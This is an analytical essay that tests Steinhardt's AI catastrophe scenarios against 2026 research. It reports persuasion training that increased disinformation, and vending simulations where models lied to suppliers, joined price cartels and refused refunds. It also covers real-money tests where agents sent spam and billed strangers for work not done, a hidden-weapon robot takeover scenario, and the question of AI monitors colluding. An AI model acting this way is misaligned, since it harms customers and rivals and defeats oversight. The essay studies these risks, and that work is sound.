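| Task and harm measured | Model | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after | Contests won against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
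| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

Harm usually rose, but from a low level and mostly by less than two percentage points. Dishonesty was neither necessary for success nor always rewarded. Llama won more contests on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate without selling noticeably better. The gain in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons.

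Larger studies with human subjects support Steinhardt's assumption about persuasion. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the individual added little. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. Training a model this way roughly resembles the process in Scenario 2, where a system improves its messages by testing them on many users. But changing a stranger's opinion in one conversation is much easier than misleading managers and regulators for years while rivals point out the problems.

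### Agents running a business

Running a business gives a model more chances to cheat than writing an advertisement does, and researchers have tested this with a simulated vending machine. The first version of the test, *Vending-Bench* (2025) by Backlund and Petersson, mostly exposed incompetence. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly treated its orders as delivered, failed to stock the machine, and closed the business within about 18 simulated days.

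The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder, and the best models finish it with large profits. A model starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year, during which suppliers may try to exploit it and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model is told that it "will be judged solely on" its final bank balance. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, about as many as the model in Scenario 1 would produce in three weeks. In an Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

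Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports widespread misconduct. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct in the solo and Arena tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for |
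| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Some of the lies got Opus 5.5 lower prices. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. At another point, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's quotes.

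Models also showed the other drives in the scenario. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculate that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than on how much harm it does. If so, that is worrying for Scenario 2, where owners weed out only the misconduct that causes obvious problems.

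Opus 5 behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors.

Even so, the most ruthless models did not earn the most. GPT-6 Astra came first without lying, and Fable 5 finished behind the better-behaved Opus 4.8 in the Arena. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. These comparisons don't show whether ruthlessness increases profits, because the models also differ in skill. A proper test would be to train versions of one model to different levels of ruthlessness and compare their profits.

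The instructions also make the result harder to interpret, since a model told that only money counts may cheat because of the prompt rather than from any lasting drive to cheat. Some models also recognised that no real people would suffer. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

### Tests with real money

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible from real customers. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that service providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. The testers cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. None of the models earned anything, and most were inactive for most of the 72 hours.

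Better models have not done much better at starting companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages to customers and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales across all 15 businesses. Three days is a very short time to judge a new company, but the results are far from the wealth that Scenario 2 assumes.

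AI agents are also weak at managing physical goods. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents ran a simulated network of vending machines in which every restocking required a paid visit. Four of the five agents did worse than simple stock-control rules.

Failure may itself encourage misconduct. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. Pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents chose, and they often chose harmful options, such as illicit dealings on the dark web. The researchers had supplied those options, so the experiment does not test whether agents would look for harmful options on their own.

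### Why competition might make firms careful

Steinhardt's argument assumes that ruthlessness earns more than it costs. The invoices and spam suggest one reason to doubt this. Email providers blocked Qwen, a recipient complained publicly about Grok, and neither model gained a customer. A firm that depends on repeat business would also lose the customers it cheated, and it could be sued. El and Zou note that American consumer law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, so some of their trained models' pitches could be illegal. But they add that such harms usually fall on the public, and that firms may be held responsible only when a court finds them liable.

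Firms might also restrain one another. UChicago Harris (2026) describes an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of companies racing to build AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental work. In the model, a catastrophe would harm every company, no matter which one caused it. A company that convincingly commits to going more slowly and safely therefore gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

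The same model also gives the opposite result, which is closer to Steinhardt's view. As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed rather than safety. Firms may even keep racing when they expect winning to do more harm than good, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival. The model covers the development of AI rather than its use in business, so it applies to Scenario 2 only by analogy.

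Liability and reputation work best against misconduct that people can see, so they should do more to prevent fake invoices than to prevent a well-hidden plan. The economic half of Scenario 2 remains plausible in a milder form, where business systems bend the rules wherever enforcement is weak.

### From ruthless business to armed takeover

The takeover needs much more than a dishonest business system. Steinhardt thought the toxin mechanism could escape detection because it would use chemistry that the AI understands better than human monitors do. He also said that the designer of a backdoor has far more freedom than the people looking for it, and cited one in Yahoo's servers that became public only years later.

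A mechanism inside a household robot is easier to inspect than a company's private servers. Any rival can buy the robot and take it apart, and in this scenario the rivals have advanced AI systems of their own and a strong motive to look for faults in it. Steinhardt compares the system only with human monitors. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that AI systems can monitor other AI systems as long as they don't collude, and rivals are unlikely to collude with a system that plans to eliminate them. If one rival found the mechanism, the robots could be recalled before the attack. The plan therefore works best if the firm is already far ahead of its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with a market competitive enough to make everyone ruthless.

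The military claim is also weaker than it first appears. The United States and China together have a little over three million active military personnel, so 300 million robots would outnumber them by about 90 to 1. But the robots are in people's homes, away from most of the two countries' weapons. A surprise attack could kill enormous numbers of civilians and still leave submarines, aircraft and military bases under human control. The system would need a way to deal with those forces, and with the power cuts and broken supply chains that would follow the attack.

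A commenter on the post suggested a route that avoids these problems. Over several years, people willingly give AI agents more and more economic power, and the agents collectively use it to gain political power by the same means humans use. This version needs no secret weapon and follows more directly from the economic half of Steinhardt's story. But it requires the agents to act together, or at least push in the same direction, without people reversing the trend.

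### Scenario 4: a stolen biology model

In Scenario 4 the AI system has no harmful drive of its own. Steinhardt imagines AlphaFold 5, a successor to Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It also understands the scientific literature and can make new discoveries. A terrorist group steals a copy and recruits a few people with doctorates in biology. The small staff and the need for secrecy slow the work, but the model speeds it up by helping solve problems as they arise. After two years the group has a virus deadlier than natural ones and threatens to release it.

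Steinhardt noted that COVID-19 infected most of the world's population, so a deadlier virus that was harder to control could kill a large fraction of humanity. He suggested that even 20% of people dying within a short time might destabilise society beyond recovery.

Steinhardt also had serious doubts. He rejected some people's speculation that a clever enough AI could design such a weapon by thought alone, or by having people follow simple instructions, because the laboratories that can design new organisms took many years to build up. They depend on equipment, tested procedures and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Published procedures often fail in a new laboratory. The terrorists might therefore fail even with a very capable model, or accidentally infect themselves.

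The two biologists Steinhardt consulted thought the scenario might be possible but leaned towards thinking it infeasible as described, mainly because the group could not test successive versions on people, as drug developers normally do. A strong theoretical understanding of biology might not make up for this. They thought other scenarios, which he deliberately left out, were more likely to lead to a virus that kills 1 to 10% of the world's population, though they were very uncertain about this too.

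That would be about 80 to 800 million deaths. Even the upper figure is below the 20% at which Steinhardt thought society might collapse, and far from extinction. The deaths would count as a catastrophe by his definition only if they set off a wider and permanent breakdown.

Steinhardt consulted biologists about the virus in Scenario 4 and computer specialists about the hacking scenarios, but the post reports no expert opinion on the robots or the toxin in Scenario 2. Both would require repeated physical experiments, which are also an obstacle for the terrorists. A large company has advantages over a terrorist group because it can run laboratories openly, hire thousands of people and test its robots for years. But it could develop only the harmless parts openly. The system would have to test the toxin mechanism without the company's engineers understanding what they were building, and mass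 production would give many more people a chance to discover it.

### Does AI help in the laboratory?

In a 2025 test by Götting and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on difficult questions about practical problems in virology. It scored 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

Language models have so far helped beginners in the laboratory less than such scores suggest. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biological laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated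 that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely.

The trial supports Steinhardt's point about tacit knowledge, but it does not reproduce his scenario, in which the terrorists include trained biologists, have two years and use a specialised model. The language models in the trial are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

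Two AI developers have taken precautions, though neither had shown that its model made an attack feasible. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

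*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats such restrictions as a way to gain time. Biological attacks have been very rare because attackers need more than information. They must also obtain materials, then produce and distribute the weapon, without being caught. But biological weapons may depend on information more than other weapons of mass destruction do, and developers will not always be able to withhold it because open models are steadily improving. The essay therefore recommends using the time to build defences that do not depend on models refusing requests, including early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these would also help against natural pandemics.

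## How likely the scenarios are

For each scenario, Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% chance that "something like it" is possible in a world that already has a system as capable as GPT-2030++. He did not say where in that range each scenario falls.

The chance that a scenario actually happens is lower. The system has to exist, it has to attempt something of the kind, and the attempt has to succeed. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scenario is possible, a 50% chance that the system exists by 2035, a 30% chance of an attempt and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds:

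0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Only the 50% comes from Steinhardt, whose median date for GPT-2030++ was 2035. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts, though more attempts make no difference if the scenario is impossible. With ten independent attempts instead of one, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 20% to 89%, and the total rises to 1.3%.

If each of the four scenarios has probability p of being possible, the chance that at least one is possible depends on how closely they are connected. It is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ if they are independent, and p if they are all possible or all impossible together.

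| Probability of each scenario | At least one, if all four stand or fall together | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. Scenarios 1 and 3 both need an AI hacker that can outpace defenders, so evidence against one counts against the other. Scenarios 1, 2 and 3 all assume that training can produce strong unwanted drives. Scenario 4 needs no such drive, but like Scenario 2, it depends on physical experiments.

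### How the forecast compares with late 2026

AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than Steinhardt expected. In 2023 he cited a median forecast of 2028 for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had expected a result like this in about 2054. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. These results seem harder to achieve than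 Steinhardt's test for 2030, which was proving five theorems from a combinatorics journal.

AI systems have also improved quickly at coding and hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores of 2025. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%). They underestimated progress on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, forecasting 62% when the best score was 82%. Competition tasks contain deliberately planted flaws, so a high score does not show that a model is superhuman at hacking well-defended systems.

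Steinhardt's median forecast of 5 times the speed of human thought is about 42 tokens a second, and several widely used models were already faster than that in 2025. He warned that the comparison is rough, since a token from a model may accomplish less than a token of human thought. The comparison is even rougher for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

The forecast for autonomous work is harder to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was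 wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few tasks long enough to challenge it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming harder still.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

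Steinhardt forecast something slightly different. He guessed that a model could run for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside help. The simulated vending-machine runs use 60 to 100 million tokens, which at his rate of 500 tokens a minute is 80 to 140 days of thought without sleep. Models can also run for a long time on hard problems. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning was more than 45,000 words long. His guess for 2030 looks too low for some kinds of work. On difficult software tasks, models had come close to it by early 2026.

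The weakest match is human-level planning and decision-making, an ability Steinhardt added without a forecast. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Many people would also fail these demanding standards, but Scenario 1 and the takeover in Scenario 2 both depend on human-level planning.

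### Less computation than expected

Steinhardt assumed that the leading model of 2030 would take about 10²⁸ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

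The hundredfold gap overstates the shortfall because four years remain until 2030. If training compute had grown at a steady rate from GPT-3 in 2020 to 10²⁸ operations in 2030, it would have reached roughly 3 × 10²⁶ by late 2026. Most Claude models are still below that trend by at least a factor of three. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which Steinhardt's calculation did not include.

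Smaller training runs reduce Steinhardt's estimate of how much work the training hardware could do. By his rules, the computing used in a run of 10²⁶ operations would be enough for about 240,000 human-years of thinking, compared with his forecast of 1.8 million. But companies now own far more hardware than one such run needs. The 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had at the end of 2024 could run about 19 million copies of a model this size at human speed, if each chip matched an H100 and worked at its maximum rate. At a tenth of that rate, they could still run nearly 2 million.

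More efficient models would make the hacking scenarios more dangerous. Under the same rules, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs about 1.6 × 10¹² operations per token, a tenth of Steinhardt's median for 2030. The 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that the hacker would seize in his scenario could then run about 76,000 copies instead of 7,500. backslashN adds that governments may not be able to control dangerous AI by monitoring only the largest computing clusters, since developers could train capable models on smaller ones. More people could then attempt an attack.

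### When experts now expect such a system

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. AI reaches this level, roughly, when an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system would plan at least as well as GPT-2030++, so on this view Steinhardt's median date of 2035 is much too late.

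Most of the change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Their methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they say the work may contain errors because they published it quickly.

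The group has overestimated the speed of AI progress before. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it.

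Opinion has also shifted outside this group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. He also notes that there are many sceptics.

In the invented example, raising the chance that the system exists by 2035 from 50% to 100% only doubles the total, to 0.6%. An earlier date would matter more for preparation, because people would have less time to secure computers, detect new viruses or learn to control AI systems.

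### Steinhardt's ranking

Steinhardt found Scenarios 2 and 3 the most plausible, followed by 1 and then 4. Both combine harmful or reckless human choices with a system that goes further than its owners wanted. He took this as support for his claim that misuse makes misalignment worse, but the support is weak because he was judging stories he had written himself. He also concluded that solving only misuse or only misalignment would probably not be enough, because Scenarios 1 and 4 each need only one of the two.

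Steinhardt had already dropped simpler scenarios because people could easily spot or prevent them, or because they seemed unlikely to succeed for other reasons. The hacking and bioweapon scenarios also turned out harder to carry out than he had expected. This moderately lowered his estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe, though he did not give the estimate from before or after.

Steinhardt's ranking may partly reflect which scenarios he checked with experts, since those he consulted found serious obstacles in Scenarios 1, 3 and 4. A chemist or a robotics engineer might have led him to rank Scenario 2 lower too.

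### Stories and base rates

The main objection to arguing from scenarios is that every added detail makes a story less probable, though often more convincing. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Steinhardt avoided part of this problem by giving probabilities for "something like" each scenario, but he did not say how different an event could be and still count, so the figures are hard to check.

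Steinhardt raised the objection himself soon afterwards in a post on the historical rate of catastrophes. He wrote that most stories are "far too specific to be probable", and that they give short chains of cause and effect when real disasters have many causes. The Black Death, for example, probably spread among people already weakened by famine. Good forecasters usually start instead from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened.

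To estimate a historical base rate, Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Frequency fell in proportion to the death toll, so he put the rate for events killing 10% at about 0.2% a year. Over 25 years, these rates give about a 40% chance of an event that kills 1% of the population and a 5% chance of one that kills 10%.

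These rates are uncertain because records of earlier centuries are incomplete and far fewer catastrophes have occurred since about 1950 than in the half-century before. Steinhardt could not determine whether the underlying rate had changed.

No new technology had caused a catastrophe by this definition, which Steinhardt counted as a reason to expect less danger from AI. But AI shares important properties with things that have caused catastrophes and extinctions. It can copy itself as a disease does, adapt quickly, and coordinate in groups as humans do. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance over 25 years, which would triple the risk. His comparison with earlier disasters gives reasons to expect an increase but doesn't show why it would be that large, which he promised to justify in his next post.

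The extra 10% is the chance that AI actually causes enormous numbers of deaths, whereas his 3% to 20% figures are only for whether each scenario is possible. For a rough comparison, suppose the whole 10% came from the four scenarios, and that they were independent. If each had a 20% chance of being possible, there would have to be a 17% chance that a capable system exists, makes an attempt and succeeds, given that at least one scenario is possible. If each had a 3% chance, that figure would have to be 87%. Unless his scenario figures were near the top of their range, much of the risk he expected must come from other scenarios.

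### What scenarios are useful for

Base rates cannot include a kind of disaster that has never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the teams would repeat the process.

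The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Insurers need the location, the amount of caesium and the wind direction to work out which buildings and workers would be affected, even though these details don't make the attack more likely.

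Carpenter and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare their process with estimates based only on past events. Under the model's assumptions, the process gives more complete and better-calibrated estimates of risk. It can also reduce excessive fear, because writing steps down makes implausible ones easier to see. This theoretical result doesn't establish that underwriters can judge unprecedented AI disasters well.

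Steinhardt did part of this work in his post. Writing out the hacking scenario led him to ask how many computers a model would need, and he found that it would run 1,000 times less efficiently on a botnet. A general warning about rogue AI would not have raised that question. But he both wrote the scenarios and set their probabilities, while Carpenter and colleagues want different people to do each. An independent reviewer would be less attached to a scenario and could estimate the probability of each step separately.

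Scenarios can also show when protecting against one danger increases another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* compares families of bad outcomes to find such conflicts, and separates measures that restrict access to AI from measures that distribute it widely. Restricting advanced biology models would make Scenario 4 harder to carry out, but restricting all advanced AI to a few firms would leave fewer rivals able to find the hidden weapon in Scenario 2.
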